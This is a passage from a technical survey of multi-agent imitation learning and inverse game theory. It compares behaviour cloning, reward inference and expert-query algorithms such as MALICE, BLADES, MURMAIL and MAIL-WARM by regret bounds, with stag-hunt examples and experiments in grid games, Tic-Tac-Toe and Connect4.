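The records contain everything needed to compute g_φ(a) in a one-shot game. If a record contains "driver 1 takes the bridge, driver 2 takes the ring road", the developer can replace driver 1's action, keep driver 2's, and look up the features of the new outcome.

In a Markov game, the deviation can also change the next state, so the features have to be summed over the rest of the episode. This sum depends on what the expert would have recommended to the other agents in later states. In the original A/B game, let the only feature be the number of points that player 1 takes. If player 1 goes to B and always takes, the feature changes by the number of times player 2 opens. This is 0 if the expert would always tell player 2 to guard and H − 1 if it would always tell player 2 to open, and records of "stay" are compatible with both.

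The calculation remains possible in a Markov game if no agent's action affects the next state, because a deviator then reaches only states from the demonstrations. It is also possible if the demonstrations cover every state a deviator can reach. Otherwise, a developer who wants to match regret needs more information about the expert or the rewards.

### Many rewards for one equilibrium

One equilibrium may reveal very little about the rewards. In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, for example, an observer always sees both hunters choose stag. The table gives one set of true payoffs they use and three alternatives compatible with this observation, the first two of which are also theirs.

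| Choices of hunters 1 and 2 | True payoffs | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Alternative 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

In every column, neither hunter gains by being the only one to switch to hare, but the games differ in other ways. In alternative 1, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so (hare, hare) is no longer an equilibrium. In alternative 2, (hare, stag) is an equilibrium. A developer who computes that equilibrium and recommends it to the real hunters gives hunter 1 a payoff of 0. Switching to stag would earn hunter 1 a payoff of 3, so the regret is 3.

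The constant payoffs in alternative 3 make every policy an equilibrium, including the uniform policy, under which each hunter tosses a fair coin. Under the true payoffs, a hunter who follows the coin earns (3 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1 on average, and one who always chooses stag earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. The uniform policy therefore has a regret of 0.5, although it is an exact equilibrium of a game that fits the data perfectly.

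For an expert who never randomises, the rewards that make it an equilibrium in every state of a discounted Markov game have the form

r_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) − L_i(s, a)

Here V_i can be any function of the state. The loss L_i is zero when everyone plays the expert's action and at least zero when only agent i departs from it. When another agent departs, L_i can be any number. (The published lemma sets L_i to zero in this last case, which would exclude the first two alternatives in the table.)

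The choice of V_i doesn't affect any regret, because it adds V_i of the starting state to the agent's return under every policy. The choice of L_i, however, can create or remove equilibria.

In the stag hunt, the developer could avoid the problem by recommending the observed (stag, stag), but that is just behaviour cloning. An inferred reward is useful only where the expert's behaviour is unknown, and a wrong choice of L_i can do damage there.

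### Many equilibria for one reward

Even a correct reward doesn't determine a policy. With the true payoffs, (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are both equilibria with no regret, though each hunter earns 3 in the first and 1 in the second. If the hunters compute their policies separately, hunter 1 may choose the stag equilibrium and hunter 2 the hare equilibrium. They then play (stag, hare), which has a regret of 3 because hunter 2 would gain 3 by switching to stag.

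A mediator can prevent this mismatch within a state, but a similar one can arise between states. Suppose player 1 can either stay at home, which earns 2 and ends the game, or go on the hunt with player 2. The expert tells player 1 to stay, and would tell both players to choose hare if the hunt took place. This is an equilibrium because player 1 would earn only 1 by going on the hunt.

A learner that knows all the true payoffs copies "stay" from the demonstrations. It has never seen the hunt, so it computes an equilibrium there and picks (stag, stag). Player 1 can now gain 1 by leaving home. Both parts of the policy look correct on their own, but the expert's "stay" was stable only because the hunt would have gone badly.

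To avoid this, the learner has to solve the whole game for an equilibrium that agrees with the demonstrations. Such an equilibrium exists, because the expert's policy is one. In the example, the observed "stay" implies that the hunt is worth at most 2 to player 1, which rules out (stag, stag). In the best case, where the recovered reward is correct, any equilibrium that agrees with the expert on all visited states has no regret and no value gap, so the learner never needs to see the expert in the hunt.

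### Searching for a reward that leaves the expert stable

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, turn the search for a suitable reward into a contest between a stabiliser and a destabiliser. The stabiliser chooses parameters θ for the payoff functions, and the destabiliser chooses a deviation for each agent. For independent agents with the observed policy π, they solve

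min_θ max_π′ Σ_i [ J_i(π′_i, π_−i; θ) − J_i(π; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the sum of what the agents could gain by deviating from π if θ were correct. When some θ makes the observed policy a Nash equilibrium, the solutions are exactly the parameters that do so. The reward player here chooses a reward that minimises the expert's gains from deviating, whereas in joint inverse reinforcement learning it chooses one under which the learner does worse than the expert.

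Finding such a θ can be easier than finding an equilibrium. If the gain from each deviation is a convex function of θ, as it is when payoffs are linear in θ, the set of solutions is convex. For one-shot games with finitely many actions, gradient methods then reach accuracy ε in on the order of 1/ε² steps. For Markov games, Goktas and colleagues prove a bound proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, which is polynomial but grows by a factor of 1,024 when ε is halved.

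Neither bound guarantees that the solution is the true θ, which the paper notes is generally impossible to identify. In the stag hunt, all four columns of the table reach the minimum of zero, including the constant payoffs. A developer has to exclude useless answers by restricting the payoff functions in advance.

The Markov version also requires more than demonstrations. To estimate what agent i gains by deviating, the algorithm simulates episodes in which agent i follows π′_i and the others follow the expert. It therefore needs the expert's policy in every state these episodes reach. In the A/B game, the simulation cannot continue once player 1 enters B, because player 2's policy there is unknown.

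When only recorded episodes are available, Goktas and colleagues look for a reward and a policy together. The policy must be an equilibrium under the reward and reproduce the recorded observations on average. This links the recommendations in different states, as the hunting example requires. Because the problem includes computing an equilibrium, they guarantee only a local solution in polynomial time. Even an exact solution can be wrong. The rewards of the twin game and the policy "stay, and open in B" fit the demonstrations of the original A/B game exactly, and the policy has no regret under those rewards, but its regret in the original game is H − 1.

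### From reward errors to regret

If the inferred reward is close to the true one, the computed equilibrium is also close to stable in the real game. Freihaut and Ramponi prove this with a decomposition like the one for the regret gap. Suppose the developer has estimated transitions T̂ and rewards r̂_i, and π̂ is a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, in which returns are Ĵ_i. Then agent i's gain from switching to π_i is

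[ J_i(π_i, π̂_−i) − Ĵ_i(π_i, π̂_−i) ] + [ Ĵ_i(π_i, π̂_−i) − Ĵ_i(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ_i(π̂) − J_i(π̂) ]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ is an equilibrium of the estimated game. The other two compare the same policy in the real and the estimated game. Each is at most the sum, over all states and joint actions, of the expected discounted number of visits times the error

e_i(s, a) = | r_i(s, a) − r̂_i(s, a) | + γ | Σ_s′ [ T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a) ] V̂_i(s′) |

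where V̂_i is the agent's value in the estimated game under the policy in question. (The published statement omits the absolute values, without which the signs are wrong.) The Nash gap is therefore at most the error along the deviator's path plus the error along the learner's own path.

With exact transitions and a reward error of at most ε_r everywhere, the gap is at most 2ε_r/(1 − γ), or 2Hε_r in a game with H steps. This bound avoids the coverage constant and the second factor of the horizon that appear in the bounds for cloning, but it requires the reward to be accurate wherever a deviator goes, including states the expert may never have visited.

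The bound can be exact, as it is in the twin game. A learner that infers the twin's rewards makes no reward error on its own path, which stays in A. If player 1 goes to B and always takes, the error is 1 in each of the remaining H − 1 steps, so the bound equals the true regret of H − 1.

### What the sample bound assumes about the expert

Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the data needed to estimate the set of all feasible rewards when the expert doesn't randomise. They assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and joint action. If rewards are at most R_max in size, the required number of samples is of order

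γ² R_max² |S| · |A_1| × … × |A_m| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

up to logarithmic factors. For five drivers with four roads each, 100 states, γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 1, this is about 830 million samples. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

These samples come from the simulator and contain no information about the expert. The proof also requires the developer to have seen each agent's expert action at least once in every state. This adds only m|S| observations, or 500 in the example, but ordinary demonstrations can't supply them for states the expert never visits.

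The assumption also makes the reward unnecessary for imitation in the same game. Once the developer has seen what a deterministic expert does in every state, a cloned policy copies the expert exactly and has a regret gap of zero, without any simulator samples. Inverse game theory therefore has no advantage under the bound in this setting. The inferred rewards could still be useful if the road network changed.

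The bound also gives the developer no way to choose a reward from the estimated set. It guarantees that for every truly feasible reward, the set contains one whose equilibrium has a Nash gap of at most ε, and a second condition keeps the set from being too large. In the stag hunt, a developer who knows the feasible set exactly can still choose alternative 2 and recommend (hare, stag).

### How many observations determine the set of payoffs

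Estimating the set itself can be hard even in a one-shot game. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) study two players with n actions each, whose choices the learner observes repeatedly. The learner must estimate the set of all payoff matrices that explain the players' strategies. With probability at least 1 − δ, every matrix in the true set must be within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa.

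For exact equilibria, no finite number of observations is enough to determine the set of possible payoffs in all games. Suppose player 2 always does the same thing. If player 1 never uses action 1, its payoff may be much lower than that of action 2. But if player 1 uses action 1 once in a million times, the two actions must have exactly the same payoff, since a player in equilibrium uses only best responses. A learner can hardly distinguish these cases after a thousand rounds, although their sets of possible payoffs are very different.

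The problem becomes solvable if each player uses every action either never or with probability at least π_min. It is also solvable if the players are only in an α-approximate equilibrium, so that each could gain up to α by switching. Barbara and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constants and logarithmic factors, for approximate equilibria only when ε is small:

| Expert's behaviour | Order of the number of observations |
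|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium, no minimum probability | No finite number suffices for all games |
| Exact equilibrium, minimum probability π_min | log(1/δ)/π_min + (n + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| α-approximate equilibrium | (n + log(1/δ))/(α ε²) |

For small π_min, the first term in the second row accounts for the observations needed to find out which actions the players use at all. In the third row, setting α = 0.01 multiplies the number of observations by 100. With the tolerance α, actions with probability much smaller than α matter little, but a slight change in the probability of an action with probability close to α can still change the set noticeably.

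These rates are the same for zero-sum and general games. They concern the whole set of payoffs, not the regret of a policy computed from one member of that set. Barbara and colleagues note that without further restrictions, such as a unique equilibrium, an equilibrium of the estimated game may do arbitrarily badly in the real game.

### What occasional mistakes reveal

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player values the entropy of its own choices with weight λ, so it uses every action but chooses costly ones less often. (Such a bonus can also make best responses less sensitive to cloning errors.) In a one-shot game, if player 2 plays b with probability ν(b), player 1's probabilities μ satisfy

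λ log( μ(a)/μ(a′) ) = Σ_b ν(b) [ r_1(a, b) − r_1(a′, b) ]

for any two of its actions. Choice frequencies therefore measure average differences in payoff, where an exact equilibrium gives only inequalities for unused actions.

Freihaut and Ramponi apply this to the true stag hunt. With entropy weights of 2 for hunter 1 and 1 for hunter 2, the hunters choose stag about 78% and 89% of the time. Suppose the observer knows the weights and knows that the payoffs are symmetric. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunter chooses stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the other chooses hare. The two frequencies give

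0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58 and 0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14

with the solution x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1. This rules out all three alternatives in the table. The four payoffs themselves remain unknown, but x and y are enough to calculate the regret of any policy, because a hunter's gain from switching depends only on such differences.

They aren't enough to calculate the value gap. Suppose (stag, stag) pays each hunter 0 and (hare, hare) pays each 5. If the hunters choose differently, the one who chose stag gets 4 and the other gets −3. Again x = 3 and y = 1, so the incentives are the same as before, but both hunters now prefer (hare, hare). A developer who inferred these payoffs and chose the equilibrium with the higher inferred payoffs would reduce each hunter's real payoff from 3 to 1. The regret would be zero, so measuring it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

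The calculation also requires the two weights to differ. If both hunters had the same weight and chose stag equally often, the two equations would be identical. Without symmetric payoffs, there would be four unknown differences and still only two equations.

Freihaut and Ramponi introduce entropy partly to make the equilibrium unique. This works in two-player zero-sum games, but not in general. In the stag hunt with an entropy weight of 0.2 for both hunters, they nearly always choose stag in one equilibrium, and each chooses it about 0.8% of the time in another. A developer who knew the payoffs and the weights would still have to choose between the equilibria.

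### When the equations have one solution

For two-player zero-sum games, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* gives an exact condition for identifying the payoffs. If player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, the choice frequencies supply m + n − 2 linear equations for the mn entries of the payoff matrix, so even a 3×3 game has only four equations for nine unknowns. The paper therefore assumes that payoffs are weighted sums of d known features. The weights are unique exactly when d of the equations are linearly independent.

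Having few features does not ensure this. Suppose the only unknown is the stake θ in rock-paper-scissors. Both players choose uniformly at any stake, and every move earns 0 on average against a uniform opponent. All four equations are then 0 · θ = 0, so the rank is zero and θ remains unknown. The developer doesn't need θ for the game itself, because uniform play has no regret at any stake, but would need it to work out whether a player would pay an entry fee to play against a flawed opponent.

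When the rank condition holds, the squared error of the estimated payoff matrix, summed over its entries, is of order

(m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N

after N observations. When it fails, the method returns a set of weights that converges to the set of feasible ones at a rate of order 1/√N.

Freihaut and Ramponi describe another structure that helps in zero-sum games. If each reward is the sum of one term for each player's action, entropy regularisation identifies the rewards up to a constant. This assumption excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, because it means the immediate benefit of one action over another in a given state never depends on what the opponent does.

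### Rare states again

In a Markov game, choice frequencies reveal the long-term value of each action, not its immediate reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* recovers the reward by subtracting the estimated value of the next state from this long-term value. The reward at one step is therefore unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and at every later one.

The error in the estimated set of rewards shrinks like 1/√N with N recorded episodes, but the theorem assumes that the expert visits every state at every step with probability at least c. This is the step-by-step version of the coverage assumption for cloning. Let p be the smallest probability with which a player uses any action. Before the bound applies, N has to exceed

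16 max(m, n) log(4H|S|/δ) / (c p²)

With ten steps, 20 states, four actions per player, c = 0.01, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 25 million episodes. The factor 1/p² appears because a small error in the frequency of a rare action causes a large error in its logarithm.

An expert in a quantal response equilibrium uses every action, so it eventually visits every state that a deviator can reach, but it may do so very rarely. With λ = 1, an action worth 10 less than the best one is e⁻¹⁰ times as likely to be chosen, or about 1/22,000. The model also doesn't fit if the real expert is a navigation service that never sends anyone over a certain bridge, because a frequency of zero would imply an infinite loss.

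The coverage requirement comes partly from estimating the expert's policy separately in each state. The equations for the weights combine all states at a given step, so the frequently visited states may supply d independent equations by themselves. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* also considers policies that share parameters across states, which lets it bound the average error over the expert's states without assuming that every state is visited often.

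In the crate game, the developer does not need to see the expert in B, because B shares its features, the red and blue crates, with D. If B instead contained a green crate that appeared nowhere else, that crate's value would not affect any decision in the demonstrations, so the developer would have to see which door player 2 guards in B or learn the value another way.

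## Learning what the expert would do after a deviation

When B holds a crate whose colour never appears in the demonstrations, a developer who can still reach the expert can ask which door player 2 should guard, which is easier than inferring the crate's value. Several algorithms query the expert in this way. They target the value gap under the deviation, the part of the regret that neither cloning nor a critic measures.

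If the group can recover from single mistakes, that part is at most 2uH times

Σ_s d_σ,φ(s) TV(s)

which is the learner's average error in the states a deviator visits. Cloning minimises the same error averaged over the expert's states, and the factor 1/β in its regret bound is the price of converting one average into the other. Tang and colleagues avoid the conversion by training on the deviator's average directly. They propose two algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, which differ in where they get the expert's recommendations.

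### Reweighting the demonstrations

MALICE uses a fixed set of demonstrations and a simulator. If σ̂ is the current policy, its loss for a new policy σ is

max_i max_φ Σ_s d_E(s) · [ d_σ̂,φ(s) / d_E(s) ] · TV(s)

The ratio in brackets weights each record. In the version of the A/B game where 1% of episodes start in B, a player 1 who always goes to B spends 99% of all steps there. A record from B therefore counts 99 times as much as it does in cloning, and a record from A counts a hundredth as much. The weights are finite only if the expert visits every state that a deviator can reach, so MALICE needs the same coverage assumption as the earlier bounds.

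In each round of training, the algorithm simulates every deviation of every agent against the current policy, computes the weights, and fits the next policy to the sum of the losses from all rounds so far. It keeps the old losses because the states a deviator visits depend on the policy, and a policy fitted only to the latest weights could reopen a gap that an earlier round had closed. Standard results on online learning guarantee that the average loss over the rounds approaches the lowest average that any single policy could have achieved on the same losses. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best on held-out data.

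If the final policy has a MALICE loss of ε against its own deviators, the performance difference lemma bounds both terms that the learner can influence by 2uHε, so

R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ 4uHε

This is the O(εuH) bound of Tang and colleagues, who also prove that its order cannot be improved. It contains no β. The change matters most when a learner has to choose between imperfect policies. Two mistakes in the A/B game, each with a cloning error of 0.001 over 100 steps, show the difference:

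| Mistake | Moment-matching error | MALICE loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" in 10% of steps in B | 0.002 | 0.099 | 9.9 |
| "Go" in 0.1% of steps in A | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0 |

A critic prefers the exploitable policy in the first row, while MALICE prefers the harmless one.

But the bound takes ε as given, and the difficulty of making ε small still depends on β. Only 1% of the records come from B, and counting each one 99 times also multiplies its chance errors by 99. MALICE cannot query the expert, so the lower bound of C_max/ε² demonstrations for non-interactive algorithms applies to it. If the learner has a separate entry for each state, the weights don't change the result, because the recorded frequencies minimise the log loss in every state whatever its weight. MALICE then returns the cloned policy.

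### Asking for the missing recommendations

BLADES drops the coverage assumption and queries the expert instead. It extends DAgger, a single-agent method that runs the learner, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, and retrains on all answers collected so far. BLADES starts from a cloned policy. In each round it runs every deviation of every agent against the current policy, asks the expert what it would have recommended in the states that come up, and retrains. Its loss is

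max_i max_φ Σ_s d_σ̂,φ(s) TV(s)

This equals the MALICE loss wherever that one is defined, since d_E(s) cancels, and it gives the same O(εuH) bound under recoverability alone.

In the original A/B game, no amount of recorded data shows how to protect player 2 in B. BLADES simulates player 1 going to B and queries the expert for player 2's action. The expert answers "guard", and one answer is enough because this expert never randomises.

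This advantage is specific to groups of agents. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, the apparent gap between cloning and query-based methods disappears for a single agent once the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. In the A/B game, the learner can represent the expert exactly, but player 2's safety still depends on the query.

Queries don't help when the expert randomises in a state the learner already sees often. In the hidden game of matching pennies, reaching an accuracy of ε = 0.1 took about 46,000 demonstrations when only one in 50 contained the hidden state. A learner who can send player 2 there in every episode needs about 930 episodes. This removes the factor C_max from the number of episodes needed but leaves the factor 1/ε².

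### Too many deviations to list

Both algorithms loop over all deviations, and a deviation assigns an action to every pair of state and recommendation. Agent i therefore has

|A_i|^(|S||A_i|)

of them. Even if we count only deviations that ignore the recommendation, a player with four actions and 72 states, as in a grid world used for later tests, has 4⁷², or about 2 × 10⁴³. Freihaut and colleagues point out in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that this makes the running time exponential in the number of states. Tang and colleagues present the algorithms as idealised, with no experiments, and leave practical versions to future work.

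The learner can avoid the loop because it needs only the worst deviation. Suppose the deviator earned a reward of TV(s) for each visit to state s. The deviation with the largest loss would then be an optimal policy for a single agent, which dynamic programming can find in time polynomial in the number of states. But TV(s) depends on the expert's recommendations, which the learner has to discover by asking the expert.

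### Following the deviator

The later algorithms solve this problem for independent players, mainly in two-player zero-sum games. In all of them, one player explores while the expert plays for the other, and the learner records the expert's actions. We take player 1 as the explorer, so the learner learns how player 2 should respond. Each algorithm then repeats this with the roles reversed.

MAIL-BRO, from *Learning Equilibria from Data*, assumes a best-response oracle, which takes the learner's policy for one player and returns the policy that exploits it best. One round consists of four steps:

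1. The oracle returns player 1's best response to the learner's current policy for player 2.
2. Player 1 uses that best response against the expert's player 2.
3. The learner records what the expert does for player 2 in a state from this run.
4. The learner shifts its policy for player 2 in that state towards the recorded action.

The learner therefore queries the expert at the states that determine the regret. Averaged over K rounds, the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities falls as 1/√K. The difference itself falls only as 1/K^(1/4), so reaching a Nash gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries.

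The oracle is a strong assumption because a best response depends on the true rewards, which the learner doesn't have. A navigation company might approximate the oracle by letting real drivers use a prototype and watching which recommendations they ignore. Without such help, the learner has to prepare for every possible best response.

MURMAIL does this by replacing the unknown reward with an artificial one. In round k, with ν_k as the learner's policy for player 2 and ν_E as the expert's, player 1 earns

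Σ_b [ ν_k(b | s) − ν_E(b | s) ]²

for visiting state s, and reinforcement learning finds the policy that collects the most of it. Freihaut and colleagues call this policy the maximum uncertainty response. No deviator, whatever its real preferences, can meet a larger average squared error, so reducing the error along this one path protects player 2 against all of them.

The square makes the reward easy to estimate. If b_1 and b_2 are two independent expert actions in the same state, then

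Σ_b ν_k(b | s)² − 2ν_k(b_1 | s) + 1[b_1 = b_2]

has exactly the right average, where the last term is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 otherwise.

Like MAIL-BRO, MURMAIL needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds to bring the squared error down to ε². But in each round it also has to train an explorer accurately enough to find squared errors of that size, which takes about 1/ε⁴ more episodes against the expert. The total is of order 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the number of queries by 256.

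This artificial reward has the opposite effect to a critic's in joint inverse reinforcement learning. There, a reward of −1 per step in B trains the obedient pair to stay out of B, whereas MURMAIL rewards player 1 for entering B as long as the learner's recommendation there is wrong. Neither reward estimates what a player wants, and the learner discards both after training.

### Exploring first and cloning afterwards

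Freihaut and colleagues introduce MAIL-WARM in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*. It removes the repeated search by using rewards that don't depend on the learner's policy. For each state s and step h, it defines a reward function that gives 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then plays N_0 episodes as player 1 against the expert's player 2, and MAIL-WARM keeps every policy the algorithm tried. In the A/B game, the reward for being in B at step 2 leads player 1 to choose "go".

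After doing this for every state and step, the algorithm plays N more episodes, each with a policy chosen at random from this collection, and records the expert's actions. Finally, it applies ordinary behaviour cloning to the new records.

The new data cover deviators well. Leaving aside states that no deviator can reach with more than a tiny probability δ, no deviator arrives at any state and action more than 2SAH times as often as the new records contain them, where A is the larger number of actions. Cloning's own guarantee then applies with 2SAH in place of C_max. The neglected states add an error proportional to δ, and the number of queries is of order

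H⁷ S³ A³ / ε²

No algorithm can improve on 1/ε² queries, because even a single-state game of matching pennies requires that many. Freihaut and colleagues extend the method to more players without the number of queries growing exponentially with the number of players.

The published query count includes only the N episodes at the end. The expert also has to play during the warm-up, which adds on the order of H⁸S⁴A²/ε queries. This term grows more slowly than the published count as ε shrinks, so the published rate in ε is still correct. At moderate accuracy, however, the warm-up can require more queries than the final episodes. With H = 10, S = 20, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, the bound for the warm-up is five times the bound for the final episodes.

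Querying the expert is also not always worthwhile. If we compare the published bounds, ignoring constants, MAIL-WARM needs fewer episodes than cloning only if C_max exceeds HSA, which is 800 in this example. For C_max = 50, cloning ordinary demonstrations has the better guarantee by a factor of 256.

In large games, a separate exploration problem for each state is impractical. Viano and colleagues, in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, give the explorer a single reward for novelty, based on d known features φ(s, a):

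√( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

Here Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over everything the explorer has done so far at that step, plus the identity matrix. The reward is high when the features point in a direction that is rare in the data, and it falls as the explorer returns to directions it has already covered. The method, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, clones the expert's recorded responses at the end, as MAIL-WARM does.

The table compares how the four query counts scale, omitting the horizon and constant and logarithmic factors. The last row also omits the bound on the unknown weights.

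| Algorithm | What guides the explorer | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | Best response from an oracle | S A² / ε⁴ |
| MURMAIL | Learner's current errors | S⁴ A⁵ / ε⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | One reward for each state and step | S³ A³ / ε² |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC | Novelty of the features | d⁴ / ε² |

The last row, like the bound for cloning with shared features, does not depend on the number of states.

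### Tests in small games

In games small enough to solve, an experimenter who knows the true rewards can measure exploitability exactly by fixing one player's learned policy and computing the other player's best response. Freihaut and colleagues used this measure in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*.

The first experiment tested cloning in the three-state game used for the lower bound. It varied how well the demonstrations covered the hidden state while holding constant C(σ_E), which counts only best responses to the expert. Cloning got worse as coverage fell and learned nothing when C_max was infinite. This supports the claim that C_max is the better predictor of whether cloning will work.

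They then compared cloning, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM on a 3×3 grid where two players race to a corner. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. The players cannot share a square, which gives 72 states. The expert was an equilibrium computed by value iteration, and each comparison used ten seeds. Cloning's Nash gap stayed constant as the data grew. The gap was smaller when the demonstrations came from a mixture of several equilibria, which visits more states, but it still didn't shrink with more data. Both query-based methods reduced the gap steadily regardless of how much of the state space the original expert covered, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

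Viano and colleagues used the same grid to separate the effect of the data from that of the features. A cloned policy had remained exploitable with both 288 separate features and 80 features for directions and distances. LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC brought the Nash gap close to zero with both sets. The features had not changed, so the improvement came from the states in which the expert was observed. The method also converged faster with 80 features than with 288, which is consistent with a bound that grows with d⁴.

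### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4

For larger games, Viano and colleagues replace the known features with features learned by a neural network. Their algorithm, DQN-Explore-BC, trains the network to predict how much novelty an explorer will still find after each move. The algorithm measures novelty using features from the network's inner layers, so it recalculates the novelty reward for old data whenever those layers change. The explorer plays complete games against an expert, and a separate network clones the expert's moves.

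The experts were programs that play perfectly. The Tic-Tac-Toe experiment used 1,000 rounds of exploration and the Connect4 experiment used 30,000, with at least one complete game per round. The Connect4 expert must therefore have supplied more than 100,000 moves for player 1 alone. Viano and colleagues ran each experiment with three seeds.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, the query-based policy minimised the Nash gap, but deep behaviour cloning did not. The game is an easy test because it has only 765 distinct positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same, so 1,000 games can cover a large share of them.

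Connect4 has about four trillion positions, too many to compute an exact best response. Viano and colleagues instead built an opponent that imitates how a deviator would exploit a cloned policy. While the solver rated the position as lost for the opponent, the opponent picked random inferior moves that didn't lose at once, to lead the learner into unfamiliar positions. Once the learner made a mistake that gave the opponent a winning position, the opponent played perfectly. Five further opponents chose moves at random in proportion to how highly the solver rated them, with increasing amounts of noise. The table shows how often the learned player 1 won.

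| Opponent | With queries | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The gain over cloning is large, but the policy is still far from an equilibrium. Player 1 can force a win in Connect4, so a perfect copy of the expert would win every game. The query-based policy failed to win in 79% of its games against the approximate best response, and a true best response would do at least as well against it.

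Viano and colleagues also tested whether exploration needs a learned strategy. On a 5×5 grid, random exploration did slightly better than their learned explorer, DQN-Explore. They also tested a chain game where only one sequence of moves leads to the exploitable state, and random play needs about 128 episodes on average to find it. Random exploration did poorly in this game, while the policy trained on DQN-Explore's data reached zero exploitability.

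### Who can answer the questions

All these experiments had an expert that answers at any time and in any state. Freihaut and colleagues concede that such an expert might not always be available. This is least of a problem when the expert is a program. A company that replaces its navigation service, for example, can usually keep the old version running and feed it simulated traffic. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, includes a single-agent test of this kind, with 400 rounds of ten episodes each and expert queries throughout. The resulting policies had lower average costs than policies trained without interaction on the same number of episodes. The gains levelled off once the data covered the relevant states, and for one type of expert the training time more than doubled.

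Human experts are a harder case. A traffic controller cannot label millions of junctions, and may have no reliable answer for a situation that the controller has always prevented. Research on robots offers some ways to ask experts fewer questions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help only when the state is unfamiliar or the robot seems likely to fail. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) saves more of the expert's time by letting the learner finish an episode alone and then sending the expert one batch of questions about the states that differ most from the existing data.

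These methods select which of the visited states to ask the expert about. They were developed for single learners, whose own mistakes lead them into new states, so a developer concerned with regret would still have to simulate players who deviate. In the A/B game, a test for unfamiliar states would flag B as soon as a simulated player 1 went there, but a test for likely failure might not, because nothing goes wrong in B while player 1 waits.

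Asking the expert questions in batches suits some multi-agent algorithms better than others. In BLADES, the learner issues the recommendations during a run, so the expert can comment afterwards. In MAIL-WARM and the methods of Viano and colleagues, the expert's action helps determine the next state, so the expert has to take part during every episode.

Existing demonstrations could further reduce the number of questions. As future work, Viano and colleagues propose starting their method from an existing dataset and adapting the amount of interaction to it. They also suggest estimating the feature-level concentrability coefficient, which would indicate whether a developer can safely rely on cloning without questioning the expert.

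## Experiments that compare the two methods

Tests of query-based algorithms measure exploitability because those algorithms are meant to reduce it, but experiments that train both behaviour cloning and a reward-based method on the same fixed demonstrations usually measure something else. Only the last of the four measures in the table estimates regret.

| Measure | How the test works | What it implies about regret |
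|---|---|---|
| Return when all agents obey | Every agent follows the learned policy | Gives the value gap; limits regret only in special cases |
| Return against fixed opponents | One side follows the learned policy and the other never adapts | At best, the gain from one particular deviation |
| Similarity of recovered and true rewards | The experimenter correlates the two | Nothing directly |
| Gain of a trained best response | One agent learns to exploit the others, who obey | Estimates regret from below |

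### When all agents obey

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extends GAIL, whose critic is a classifier, to several agents. The method, MAGAIL, has a centralised version in which all agents share one reward and a decentralised version with a classifier for each agent.

One set of experiments compared MAGAIL with cloning in simulations where simple agents move around a plane. In the navigation task, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In the communication task, a speaker that can see the goal but cannot move directs a listener that can move but cannot see the goal. Each demonstration lasted 50 steps. The table gives the average returns of cloning and centralised MAGAIL.

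| Demonstrations | Navigation, cloning | Navigation, MAGAIL | Communication, cloning | Communication, MAGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −56.8 | −46.7 | −21.3 | −15.7 |
| 200 | −43.1 | −23.1 | −13.3 | −7.1 |
| 300 | −35.7 | −21.5 | −11.4 | −7.1 |
| 400 | −25.8 | −15.3 | −10.0 | −7.1 |
| Expert | −13.5 | −13.5 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

In both tasks, MAGAIL did better with 200 demonstrations than cloning did with 400. But MAGAIL started from a cloned policy and then trained in the simulator, whereas the cloning baseline had no simulator training. The comparison therefore measures what adversarial training adds to cloning.

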